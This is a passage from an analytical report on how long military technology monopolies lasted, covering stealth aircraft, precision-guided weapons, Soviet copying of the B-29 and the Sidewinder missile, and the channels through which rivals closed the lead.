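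Gilli and Gilli concede in War on the Rocks that better radar and signal processing have eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft. Brow writes that by 2014 rivals' missiles and sensors had "levelled the playing field considerably" against American stealth and guided weapons. The Pentagon was then asking for money for a new generation of technology, so it had a reason to stress how far the old advantage had shrunk.

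In June 2025, seven B-2 stealth bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites and, by the American account, nobody fired at them. Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defenses, so stealth deserves only some of the credit. On March 19, 2026, during the next war, Iranian fire damaged an F-35A over central Iran. bne IntelliNews' *US F-35 hit by Iranian fire in first confirmed hit* (2026) calls it the first known battle damage to an F-35. US Central Command said the pilot landed safely, but at first confirmed only an emergency landing. In September, an inspector general's report blamed "enemy fire," according to the Taiwanese outlet SUN Media (2026).

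Some commentators go further and say that Iran shot the aircraft down. According to another Taiwanese outlet, Newtalk (2026), they cite a Congressional Budget Office table of equipment losses that includes an F-35. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the aircraft as damaged. Both entries could be correct if the aircraft landed but was not worth repairing.

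Iran's video of the attack, if genuine, shows that the crew tracked the F-35 with a camera or heat sensor, which radar stealth does little to defeat. Such sensors send out no signal that would warn the pilot, but they have a short range and clouds can block them. TWZ's *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* (2026) counted more than 13,000 American sorties in 39 days. Nobody has published how many of those were by F-35s, so we cannot calculate a loss rate, but one hit is far too few to show that Iran had removed most of stealth's advantage.

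### What the Soviet collapse added

The Soviet Union did not field a stealth aircraft in the eight years between the F-117's entry into service and the Soviet collapse. This is weak evidence about whether it could have, because the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years to develop. The F-117 took only eight, counting from Lockheed's first studies in 1975, but the Soviets started later and without the same flight-control experience.

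If a serious Soviet program had begun around 1981, soon after Brown's announcement, and had taken as long as the F-22, it would have produced an aircraft in about 2001. The American lead would then have been 18 years instead of 34. On that rough assumption, the difficulty of the technology accounts for about half of the lead and the Soviet collapse for the other half. A fighter that the Mikoyan design bureau was developing in the 1980s, later called the 1.44, provides some direct evidence of the collapse's effect. It had some features to reduce its radar reflection, but the money ran out after 1991 and it did not fly until 2000. If the Soviet Union had survived, the 1.44 would probably have been in service in the 1990s, though it was less stealthy than an F-22.

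The Soviet collapse was also partly related to the contest. In 1982 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, warned in a book about the accelerating pace of American military science and the danger of stagnation. An economy that could not keep up in electronics might have struggled to build stealth aircraft even if the state had survived, in which case 18 years is too short an estimate.

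For most of the 1990s no country had both the ability and the motive to compete. Russia had designers but no money. China had just seen the F-117 used over Baghdad but could not yet build a modern fighter. Several of America's allies could perhaps have built a stealth aircraft, but they had no need to match the United States and later bought the F-35. The monopoly therefore lasted so long partly because stealth aircraft are hard to build and partly because the United States had no serious challenger in those years.

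The lack of a rival also led the United States to cut production. It had planned 132 B-2s but built 21, and it ended F-22 production at about a quarter of the number first planned. China's J-20 fleet outgrew the F-22 fleet partly because the United States had stopped building F-22s.

### Length on the four clocks

| Capability | Demonstration lag | Fielding lag |
|---|---|---|
| Any stealth aircraft, United States over China | 33 years (1977–2011) | 34 years (1983–2017) |
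| Any stealth aircraft, United States over Russia | 32 years (1977–2010) | 37 years (1983–2020) |
| Stealth air-superiority fighter, United States over China | 20 years (1990–2011) | 12 years (2005–2017) |
| Stealth air-superiority fighter, United States over Russia | 19 years (1990–2010) | 15 years (2005–2020) |
| Stealth bomber, United States over either | At least 37 years (from 1989) | At least 29 years (from 1997) |

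The first two rows compare an American attack aircraft with later and more capable fighters, so they overstate how long a rival needed to match any one design. The bomber row is censored because neither China nor Russia has publicly put a stealth bomber into service. US Air Force intelligence expected Chinese and Russian stealth bombers from 2025 onward, according to Inside Defense's *USAF intel eyes new Russian, Chinese bombers in 2020s*.

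The parity lag for stealth fighters is roughly 20 years, from 2005 to the mid-2020s, if the J-20 is about as good as the F-22. If the J-20 is clearly worse, the lag has not ended. No countermeasure has yet removed most of the advantage of stealth, so the neutralization lag has continued since the F-117's first effective use, in the 1991 Gulf War.

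## Precision-guided weapons and the networks that aim them

Stealth helps an aircraft reach a defended target, but the crew still has to hit it. In the fall of 1944, only 7 percent of the US Eighth Air Force's bombs landed within 1,000 feet of the aim point, according to Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*. A precision-guided weapon corrects its course after launch and usually lands within a few meters.

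The United States had a long monopoly on what Soviet theorists called the reconnaissance-strike complex, though never on guided weapons in general. The complex links sensors, command networks and guided weapons so that a force can find a target and hit it within minutes. By 2026 China had probably built its own version of this complex for the western Pacific. Cheap drones and missiles had also let smaller states and armed groups hit many targets without such a system.

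### Three ways to guide a weapon

Laser guidance needs somebody to point a laser at the target. A four-quadrant detector in the bomb's nose compares the reflected light in each quadrant to work out which way the fins should steer the bomb. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) describes how American crews first did this in Vietnam. One F-4 fighter circled the target and held the beam on it for about 30 seconds, while another dived and released the bomb. Cloud, smoke or haze could block the light.

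Inertial guidance uses no signals from outside the weapon, so an enemy cannot jam it. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up to estimate the weapon's position. Small errors accumulate, however. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount b, the position is wrong by ½bt² after time t. An error of 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts a bomb 4.5 meters off after 30 seconds and a cruise missile 1,800 meters off after ten minutes.

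Satellite navigation corrects this drift. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites to calculate its position. The American JDAM (Joint Direct Attack Munition) is a tail kit that adds satellite and inertial guidance to an ordinary bomb. When B-2 bombers first used it, against Serbia in 1999, about half the bombs landed within 4 meters of the aim point. The kit works through cloud, and a complete 2,000-pound bomb cost less than $33,000. But the bomb flies to fixed coordinates, so it misses if the target has moved.

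### How accuracy replaces numbers

Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the weapons land. Suppose that misses are random and centered on the target, and that a weapon must land within a distance r to destroy it. The number of weapons needed for a 90 percent chance of success is then about

3.3 × (CEP/r)²

Halving the error therefore cuts the number of weapons to a quarter.

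Watts gives a CEP of 500 feet for American pilots who dive-bombed heavily defended targets in North Vietnam with unguided bombs. A 2,000-pound bomb destroys most targets if it lands within 15 to 20 feet of them. In 1969 about 85 percent of laser-guided bombs worked, and the ones that worked missed by 9.6 feet on average. In the table, r is 20 feet and the laser-guided CEP is rounded to 10 feet.

| Weapon | CEP | Chance that one bomb succeeds | Bombs for a 90 percent chance |
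|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bomb | 500 feet | 0.1 percent | About 2,100 |
| Laser-guided bomb, if all work | 10 feet | 94 percent | 1 |
| Laser-guided bomb, if 15 percent fail | 10 feet | 80 percent | 2 |

By these figures, guidance cuts the number of bombs needed about a thousandfold. The comparison overstates the advantage, because crews dropped early guided bombs in less dangerous places and many targets are easier to hit than this one. Conetta (2017) estimates that destroying a target takes about 2 percent as many weapons as in the Vietnam era, a fiftyfold reduction that is still enough to change what a small air force can attempt.

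### Vietnam, 1972

The Thanh Hoa Bridge carried most of the supplies moving south from Hanoi. The United States flew about 870 sorties against it between 1965 and 1968 and lost eleven planes, but never brought down a span. On May 13, 1972, fourteen F-4s attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. Trains could not use it for the rest of the year, although the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again and the Americans had to attack it again. *Evolution of Precision Strike* cites US Air Force figures from Mehuron showing that dropping a bridge span took 200 tons of bombs in 1965 and 12.5 tons in 1972.

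The US Air Force was slow to build on this success. Fighter pilots took pride in their skill at dive-bombing, and commanders doubted that lasers would work under European clouds. The service made guided bombs the basis of its strike forces only after 1991, nearly two decades after it had shown what they could do.

### The weapon and the system

Other countries had guided weapons early. A German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with a radio-guided bomb in 1943. The Soviet Union had copied the American Sidewinder air-to-air missile by the early 1960s, and in 1967 an Egyptian boat sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet anti-ship missiles. By 2013 at least ten countries, including Iran, were making guided rockets, shells or missiles.

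*The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) distinguishes precision-guided weapons from the reconnaissance-strike complex by whether an attack needs a targeting network that works almost in real time. In January 1991 an F-117 hit a telephone exchange in Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb. The planners already knew where the building was, so they chose the target much as their predecessors had in the Second World War. An American drone strike on a Taliban commander in Pakistan needed such a network, because the crew in Nevada could not have found him or fired at him without satellite links and constant surveillance.

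### A Soviet theory of American weapons

The Americans tested such a system before they had thought much about its consequences. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Assault Breaker, a project to destroy Soviet tank columns far behind the front. An airborne radar would find the tanks, and missiles would scatter guided bomblets over them within minutes. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the approach was feasible.

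Soviet officers expected precision-guided systems to strike ten times deeper than the weapons of the Second World War, and each shot to have a 60 to 90 percent chance of destroying its target. Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, wrote in 1984 that new conventional weapons were becoming nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction. If he was right, the tank armies the Soviet Union had spent the previous decade building would lose much of their value.

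Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled in a foreword published by the Washington defense think tank CSBA that his office noticed these worries and decided to intensify them by investing further. The Pentagon as a whole took almost a decade to accept the Soviet view that warfare was changing, according to *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*.

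*The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* concludes that the Soviets understood the reconnaissance-strike complex better than the Americans did but never put their ideas into practice. They were as much as ten years behind in computers, and Mikhail Gorbachev chose to compete less with the United States so that he could repair the economy. The Soviets also had the theory behind stealth but did not build a stealth weapon.

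### From the Gulf War to 2003

The 1991 Gulf War made guided weapons famous, but fewer than 8 percent of the munitions in the American air campaign were guided. An official American study found that a ton of guided bombs typically replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones for each target destroyed. Stealthy F-117s flew 2 percent of the sorties but struck 40 percent of the strategic targets.

In 1991, American aircraft had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when crews nearby saw them fire. Watts concludes that the United States had most of the system's parts but had not yet joined them into a network that could hit a target before it moved.

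By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 60 percent of the air campaign's munitions were guided. More than 90 percent of sorties received updated target information in flight, whereas in 1991, 20 percent received or changed their targets after takeoff. On April 7, 2003, a B-1 bomber hit a building in Baghdad 12 minutes after commanders decided to attack it. The bombs landed where the crew aimed them, but Saddam Hussein, the intended target, survived because the intelligence was wrong or out of date.

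### Why so few countries built it

In the 1990s many American analysts expected rivals to copy long-range precision strike quickly. Two decades later, it was still close to an American monopoly and had spread more slowly than atomic weapons did after 1945, as The National Interest's *Precision Strike* points out.

Watts gives two reasons. Few countries had a pressing need for such a system, and the parts were very hard to combine under combat conditions. Britain and France had the technical ability but would not pay for it. Russia had little money and fought its wars close to home.

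This monopoly depends partly on how Watts defines it. His test is the ability to mount high-volume strikes in distant theaters, which only a country with worldwide commitments would want. China needs to find and hit American ships and bases in the western Pacific, a smaller but still difficult task. A ballistic missile takes about ten minutes to reach a warship 1,000 nautical miles away. In that time, an aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots can travel five nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere within an area of 79 square nautical miles. The missile therefore needs updates on the ship's position during flight.

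In 2012 the Pentagon estimated that China had only 75 to 100 missiles of the DF-21 family, and the anti-ship version had not been fully tested against a moving ship. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China estimated that it had about 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles of all types. China completed its own global satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 2020. That August it fired anti-ship missiles into the South China Sea, and a retired Chinese colonel later said they had hit a moving vessel. China now has at least some of the network needed to aim its missiles, although hitting a ship would be harder in a war, when the United States would attack the satellites and radars.

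### Cheap precision

Smaller states and armed groups can do without most of the network if their targets stay still. They also don't have to pay for satellites, because anyone with a receiver can use the signals. Watts describes a kit costing less than $3,000 that screws into an ordinary artillery shell and reduces the CEP at 30 kilometers from 260 meters to 30. If a shell is lethal within 50 meters, the formula above shows that a 90 percent chance of success takes about 90 unguided shells or two guided ones.

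On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and an oil field at Khurais, briefly stopping about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, claimed responsibility, but the Saudi and American governments blamed Iran. Saudi officials displayed the remains of 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. Causing this much disruption would once have taken an air force. If Iran was responsible, the attack is evidence of what a middle-sized state could do, and weaker evidence of what armed groups could do alone.

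Criminals have also learned to use drones. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). The paper adds that war veterans can pass on practical skills that are hard to learn from published instructions.

Ukraine uses cheap weapons against moving targets too. In the first two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, it sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and with drone boats that cost about $300,000 each. Near the front, both armies have built short-range reconnaissance-strike complexes, largely from commercial parts, in which one small drone finds a vehicle and another hits it minutes later.

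Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory came up earlier, calls this development "precise mass." He argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that armed forces used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones, but that cheap electronics and software now let them have many accurate ones. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says that war is increasingly different but that not everything has changed.

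### Is American dominance ending?

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the security analyst Paul Scharre argues that the United States is losing the technological dominance it had in the age of stealth and precision-guided weapons. His main evidence is the war with Iran from February 28 to April 8, 2026. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Iran also destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including an E-3 radar plane worth $300 million. When the article appeared in June, Iran's government was still in power and controlling traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

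Scharre also finds that the United States is bad at making cheap weapons. Ukraine produces four million drones a year, while the US Army was buying 50,000.

The war supports a narrower claim than Scharre's: the United States lost its protection from accurate attack, which is serious, but not its lead in the complete system of guided weapons and the networks that aim them. Iran did much of its damage at air bases and radar sites, whose positions it already knew. It did not show that it could find and hit moving forces far away, whereas American planners often redirected aircraft to new targets in mid-flight. The American failure to achieve its aims is also weak evidence of technical decline, since the United States failed in Vietnam while it had the best guided bombs in the world.

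Mahnken (2011) had already warned in *Weapons* that precision weapons were spreading to other countries and armed groups after giving the United States an edge for twenty years. He was right about the weapons, but the spread was slow enough that analysts in 2026 could still present it as the start of a new era.

### Jamming, hiding and shooting back

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, so their signals are very faint on the ground and a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Daniel Patt, an American defense analyst, told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from about 70 percent when Ukraine first used it to 6 percent six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming.

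Jamming has affected some guided weapons less than others. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred meters if they lose contact with the pilot, according to Scharre (2026). Others fly up to 600 miles without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Both armies also control some drones through a long optical fiber, which radio jammers cannot affect.

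Defenders can also deprive precision-guided weapons of good targets. China has dug about 5,000 kilometers of tunnels for its missile forces. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Drones over Ukraine have forced both sides to spread out their troops, which makes the troops harder to hit but also harder to gather in sufficient numbers for an attack.

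Interceptors work, but they are expensive. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as an Iranian Shahed drone, which costs about $35,000 or less. That ratio is a poor guide to whether to fire, because it leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Firing a Patriot to protect a $300 million E-3 radar plane makes sense even if the drone has only a 2 percent chance of destroying it. Supply is the bigger problem. Scharre reports that the United States used about half its Patriot missiles during the war with Iran, and between 50 and 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles. Merops, an interceptor built to stop drones, costs about $15,000, so drones' cost advantage may shrink once such interceptors are available in large numbers.

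### Biddle's case against a revolution

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks people exaggerate how much new weapons change war. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that by 1918 armies had worked out how to survive modern firepower. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while others shoot at the enemy to keep them from firing back. More accurate weapons cause heavy losses mainly in armies that do this badly, because armies that do it well offer few targets.

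Biddle argues that the 1991 Gulf War was so one-sided because Iraqi troops had prepared their positions poorly and American technology allowed US forces to exploit those mistakes. He argues that better soldiers with the same equipment would have lost fewer tanks. Brookings' *Beware the "RMA'nia!"* adds that weather, dust and smoke seriously degraded American sensors in that war, and that Iraqi countermeasures did not test the advanced munitions.

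In a 2023 essay on Ukraine, Biddle noted that tank losses there were no worse than in major battles of the world wars, and that attackers with similar weapons advanced quickly against thin defenses but hardly at all against deep ones. Those results should have varied less if the weapons had decided them.

Biddle's evidence on Ukraine is now dated, since drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties. His general argument has held up better, because soldiers still survive by digging in, hiding and spreading out, and drones have made these methods more necessary. But his argument is mostly about land battles, and cheap precision weapons have made the most difference against oil refineries, airfields and warships, which cannot scatter into a tree line as troops can.

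Biddle, as cited by Scharre, also found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the two sides' technology was less than three years apart on average. This suggests that a lead like the American one in 1991 is rare between countries that go to war. However, the figure does not measure how long monopolies last. Many of those wars were between neighbors who bought from the same few suppliers, and the data leave out great-power rivals who never fought each other.

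### Length on the four clocks

The United States first used laser-guided bombs in 1968, and Soviet aircraft had laser-guided missiles by the mid-1970s. The reconnaissance-strike complex could be dated to 1991, when most of its parts were first used together in combat, or to 2003, when the network was working well. The best date for a Chinese regional version is the mid-2010s, when China had anti-ship ballistic missiles in service.

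| Capability | Fielding lag |
|---|---|
| Laser-guided weapons, United States over the Soviet Union | About 8 years |
| Regional reconnaissance-strike complex, United States over China | About 12 to 25 years |
| Worldwide reconnaissance-strike complex, United States over any rival | At least 23 to 35 years, still running |

The demonstration lag for the reconnaissance-strike complex was at most 38 years, from the Assault Breaker tests of 1982 to China's reported hit on a moving ship in 2020. China may have succeeded earlier in secret. The parity lag has not ended worldwide. It may have ended near China's coast, but only a war would show whether it has.

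The neutralization lag for Excalibur in Ukraine was about six weeks. Guided weapons as a whole have not been neutralized more than fifty years after the attack on the Thanh Hoa Bridge, because designers have so far found ways around each countermeasure.

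## How the monopolies ended: copying, theft, purchase and countermeasures

In the eight cases, rivals acquired the innovator's capability through five channels: espionage, the capture of equipment or people, émigrés and defectors, purchase, and independent reinvention. Most rivals used several channels, and in three cases nobody can say which mattered most.

The main channel in the table is the one that supplied most of the capabilities the rival still lacked. Every rival also did a lot of its own work, so independent reinvention is listed as the main channel only where outside help seems to have made little difference.

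| Monopoly | Main channel | Contributing channels |
|---|---|---|
| Greek fire, Byzantines over Arabs | None can be isolated | Capture of equipped ships; the defector Euphemios; independent work with petroleum |
| Heavy cannon, Ming over Manchus | Capture of gunsmiths | Defection of Ming gunners |
| Dreadnought, Britain over Germany | Independent reinvention | Sale, through a British company's turbine plant in Germany |
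| Jet engine, Britain over the Soviet Union | Sale of British engines | Capture of German engines and engineers |
| Nuclear weapons, United States over the Soviet Union | Espionage for the atomic bomb; independent reinvention for the hydrogen bomb | Capture of German uranium |
| Quiet submarines, United States over the Soviet Union | None can be isolated | Espionage; illegal sale of machine tools; independent work |
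| Stealth aircraft, United States over China | None can be isolated | Espionage; capture of an F-117 wreck; independent work |
| Regional reconnaissance-strike complex, United States over China | Probably independent reinvention | Capture and espionage for some individual weapons |

Espionage was the main channel only for the atomic bomb, and even there it probably saved the Soviets no more than two years. The table may understate the importance of espionage, because historians know only about the spying that somebody exposed or admitted. But governments that lose a lead have a motive to blame thieves or careless allies, as American officials did after the Toshiba sale.

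Captured equipment was often not enough to end a monopoly. The Bulgars apparently made no use of the Byzantine siphons they took, and the Manchus needed gunsmiths as well as guns. But Soviet engineers copied two advanced American weapons mainly by taking captured examples apart.

### The Tu-4: a bomber copied in 23 months

The Boeing B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Developing and producing it cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The crew sat in pressurized compartments and aimed the guns by remote control, with the help of analog computers. The Soviet Union asked for 120 B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid program, but received none.

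On July 29, 1944, a B-29 damaged on a raid against Japanese-held Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed there soon afterward and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them leave secretly through Iran but kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years.

Tupolev's bureau took one B-29 apart, kept another untouched for reference and flew the third. Engineers measured, weighed and photographed every part and worked out what it was made of. The project involved 900 research institutes and factories and produced 105,000 drawings, according to Warfare History Network. Stalin wanted an exact copy, because changing one part would mean changing others. Tupolev, who had been a prisoner until 1941, also feared that Beria would treat any deviation as treason.

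An exact copy was still impossible. Soviet mills could not make aluminum sheet in American thicknesses, so the engineers decided for each part whether slightly thicker or thinner metal would do. They kept the aircraft within 1 percent of its planned weight. They used a Soviet engine because Soviet factories had for years built engines under license from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engine, and already had a good substitute. FAS notes that this engine kept the B-29's turbocharger and heat-resistant bearings. The bureau did copy the gun-aiming computers, which needed many parts that Soviet industry had never made.

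The Tu-4 first flew on May 19, 1947, 23 months after Stalin ordered the B-29 copied and 34 months after the first B-29 landed in the Soviet Union. Three Tu-4s appeared at a Moscow air show that August. Western observers hoped they were the three interned B-29s, until a fourth aircraft, a passenger version, flew past. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s, and in October 1951 one made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb.

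The B-29 first flew in September 1942, so the demonstration lag was four years and eight months, of which the copying took less than half.

However, a copy becomes obsolete along with the original. By 1950 jet fighters could catch a Tu-4 as easily as a B-29, and the Americans had been flying a jet bomber, the B-47, since December 1947. The Air & Space Forces Association article argues that the larger benefit was to Soviet industry, which had to learn to make modern plastics, lubricants and electronics. That is plausible, but Soviet factories were also learning from captured German equipment in the same years, so nobody can say how much of their progress came from the B-29.

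### The K-13: a missile copied in 17 months

The Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that steers toward the heat of a jet engine. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, dates the missile's first successful firing to September 1953 and its full deployment on aircraft carriers to July 1956. A small US Navy team designed it largely from existing parts and built the guidance into the missile so that an ordinary fighter could carry it. This simplicity made the missile cheap and easier to copy.

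In 1958 the air forces of Taiwan and Communist China fought over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese MiG-17s could fly higher and faster than Taiwan's F-86s, so the United States rushed Sidewinder missiles to Taiwan. On September 24, Taiwanese pilots fired six of them in the first air combat with guided missiles and shot down four aircraft, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. But one missile hit a MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. The Chinese also collected pieces of missiles that had missed.

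Soviet experts went to China to examine the finds, and on November 28 their government ordered a copy. China delayed handing over the Sidewinder's seeker, the heat sensor in the missile's nose. Soviet industry could not yet make the American propellant and used a weaker one. Two institutes competed to design a seeker modeled on the American one. Critics tried to stop the project, arguing that the Sidewinder had not performed well over Taiwan.

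Test launches of the copy, called the K-13, began in March 1959 and mass production in February 1960, according to missilery.info. The Soviets took about six months from the capture to a first launch and 17 months to production. The fielding lag, counted from 1956, is given as four to six years because some units received the K-13 soon after production began, but the main version did not officially enter service until March 1962.

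Espionage may have helped too. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who had been air attaché in Washington, gave the Soviets information about the Sidewinder, although Soviet accounts credit only the captured missiles.

The copy had the original's faults. A pilot could use it only from behind the target, and the sun could distract the seeker. In one battle in November 1968, Egyptian pilots fired 13 and shot down two Israeli fighters. But Soviet engineers learned a great deal from the missile, and one of them, Gennady Sokolovsky, compared it to a university course in building missiles. The Soviets gave China the full production documents in 1961 and exported the K-13 to dozens of countries, so this one capture spread heat-seeking missiles through much of the world.

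In both cases the copyists already had a large aircraft industry and could replace the parts they could not reproduce. Newer weapons are harder to copy this way. Gilli and Gilli report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s.

### What the CIA thought copying was worth

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a permanent organization for acquiring foreign technology. The most detailed public account of it is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The study is unsigned, but the CIA almost certainly wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told the recipient of *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the study's graphics and style might look familiar.

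Soviet weapons designers sent requests for particular Western documents and equipment to the Military Industrial Commission, which ran arms production. The commission assigned the requests to the intelligence services and other agencies. Each year it reported how many requests they had met and how much money the material had saved. The American study draws on these Soviet figures, so it largely measures the gains that users of the material reported.

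They said they had gained a lot. From 1976 to 1980 the agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests, and the material saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs. In the early 1980s it helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year, shortening those at an advanced stage by up to two years and those at an early stage by up to five. Documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar, for example, saved about five years and $55 million of research. Yet about 90 percent of the 100,000 documents the agencies collected each year were unclassified.

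A second program bought factory equipment through front companies and false export papers. In about ten years it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. According to the study, this program was the main reason the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985.

The savings figures have several problems. According to the study, Soviet managers tended to inflate them, but they are conservative overall because they probably left out capital costs. The Soviets also set aside about 500 million rubles a year to buy the material, or 2.5 billion over the five years in which they saved 1.4 billion. They met only about a third of the requests each year and probably spent much less than they had set aside, but the net saving may still have been small. American officials also had a reason to stress the losses, because they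 wanted tighter export controls. The study's release in September 1985 was front-page news in The New York Times (*U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms*, 1985).

The study also found that the Soviets still took about as long to field a new weapon. They used the time they saved to make their weapons more advanced or to work on other projects. A secret American estimate from 1983, released with the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, concluded that Western technology had cut program costs and freed Soviet resources. The years that designers reported saving on a project are therefore a poor measure of how much sooner an American monopoly ended.

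The Office of the Secretary of Defense study concluded that copying kept the Soviet Union dependent on the West for new ideas. The Soviets had nearly all the important military technologies, but they had to follow the direction the West chose. Their copy of one Intel microprocessor even kept most of the American part number. The study predicted that as chips became more complex, each would take longer to copy and the Soviets would fall further behind.

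The Tu-4 fits this argument, since it was out of date soon after it entered service. But the study attributes the dependence to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation. If those were the causes, a country with better institutions could copy without becoming dependent. Japan did so before the First World War. It bought British warships, tested them and improved on them. Gilli and Gilli report that by 1912–13 it was commissioning ships larger and faster than their British counterparts. Copying probably kept the Soviet Union from falling further behind, but it did not move ahead because of its institutions.

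### Copying compared with countermeasures

A rival can also respond with a countermeasure instead of a copy, but as Gilli and Gilli point out, this only cancels the innovator's advantage. A state that wants to use the capability has to acquire it. German mines and submarines could keep British battleships away from the German coast, but Germany also built dreadnoughts because it wanted a fleet that could challenge Britain at sea. The Soviet Union had no defense that could reliably stop an atomic attack, and a bomb of its own would let it threaten one in return.

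Rivals tended to choose countermeasures when they were already under attack or only needed to stop the innovator. Russia did not need to copy the Excalibur artillery shell, because within weeks its jamming could make most of the shells miss. But some countermeasures were expensive, such as Siena's new walls.

Countermeasures also worked less often than their speed and low cost might suggest. Gunpowder artillery is the only one of the eight cases in which a countermeasure clearly removed most of the advantage, and it did so only in places that could afford the new walls. No countermeasure has done as much against dreadnoughts, jet engines, nuclear weapons, quiet submarines, stealth aircraft or guided weapons as a whole. More often, rivals defeated one model of a weapon, and the innovator then changed it.

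The Sidewinder became less effective partly because enemy pilots learned to evade it. In tests and over Taiwan, about 60 percent of the missiles destroyed their targets, although that figure looks high for the combat over Taiwan, according to The War Zone. By the end of the American bombing campaign of 1965–68 against North Vietnam, the rate had fallen to 10–15 percent, according to Young. North Vietnamese pilots knew the missile's specifications from Soviet espionage, and when they saw a launch they turned too sharply for the missile to follow, which required almost nothing of them. American crews also lowered the rate by firing from the wrong positions, damaging missiles in handling, and flying low over hot ground that confused the seekers.

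The US Navy then retrained its pilots and improved the missile. A version produced from 1976 could attack from any direction, including head-on, and turned so well that experts doubted any existing aircraft could escape it.

North Vietnamese MiG pilots made sharp turns to evade attack, but they also used the K-13 missile to shoot down American aircraft. In 1966 they fired 46 K-13s and claimed 16 aircraft.

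### Learning that something works

Once a state uses a new technology, its rivals know at least that the technology is feasible, so they no longer risk spending a fortune on something impossible. Brow argues that this knowledge prompts them to decide how to respond. The bombing of Hiroshima had this effect on Stalin, though his spies' earlier reports had not.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave a smaller example in his memoirs, which TIME excerpted. Soviet specialists had rejected his proposal to put ballistic missiles in underground silos. Then his son read in an American journal that the United States was digging silos, and Khrushchev ordered work to begin. Silos protect missiles from attack, so the Soviets were copying a countermeasure. Khrushchev may have exaggerated his own foresight. He thought the Soviets didn't finish the conversion until after he left office in 1964, so the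 news sped up the decision more than the construction.

Soviet approval procedures gave extra weight to foreign successes. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it. A designer could make a strong case by pointing to an American example, but probably had a harder time with a new idea. This may partly explain why Soviet aircraft designers ignored Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on radar reflections until the Americans had used it.

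The effect of knowing that a weapon works is hard to separate from the effect of getting hold of one. The US Navy published a photograph of the Sidewinder in 1956, but the Soviets ordered a copy only in November 1958, nine weeks after the missile's first use in combat. By then they knew it could shoot down jets, and they could also study the captured missiles.

Combat also helps rivals find countermeasures, because they can try different responses and see which ones work. The Russians could adjust their jamming against Excalibur while Ukraine was firing it at them. But Young notes that the 1958 fighting over the Taiwan Strait ended before China's air force could develop a response to the Sidewinder.

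## How long the monopolies lasted and whether newer ones end sooner

Four of the eight monopolies ended within about five years of the innovator's first operational unit, and the other four lasted at least twelve. Newer monopolies did not end sooner. The three that began after 1960 all outlasted the four that began between 1626 and 1945.

The table gives each monopoly's length in years against the innovator's main rival.

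| Monopoly | Demonstration lag | Fielding lag | Parity lag | Neutralization lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire, Byzantines over Arabs | Unknown | 125–230 | 230–330, or never ended | Unknown |
| Heavy cannon, Ming over Manchus | 5 | 5 | 7–16 | 5 |
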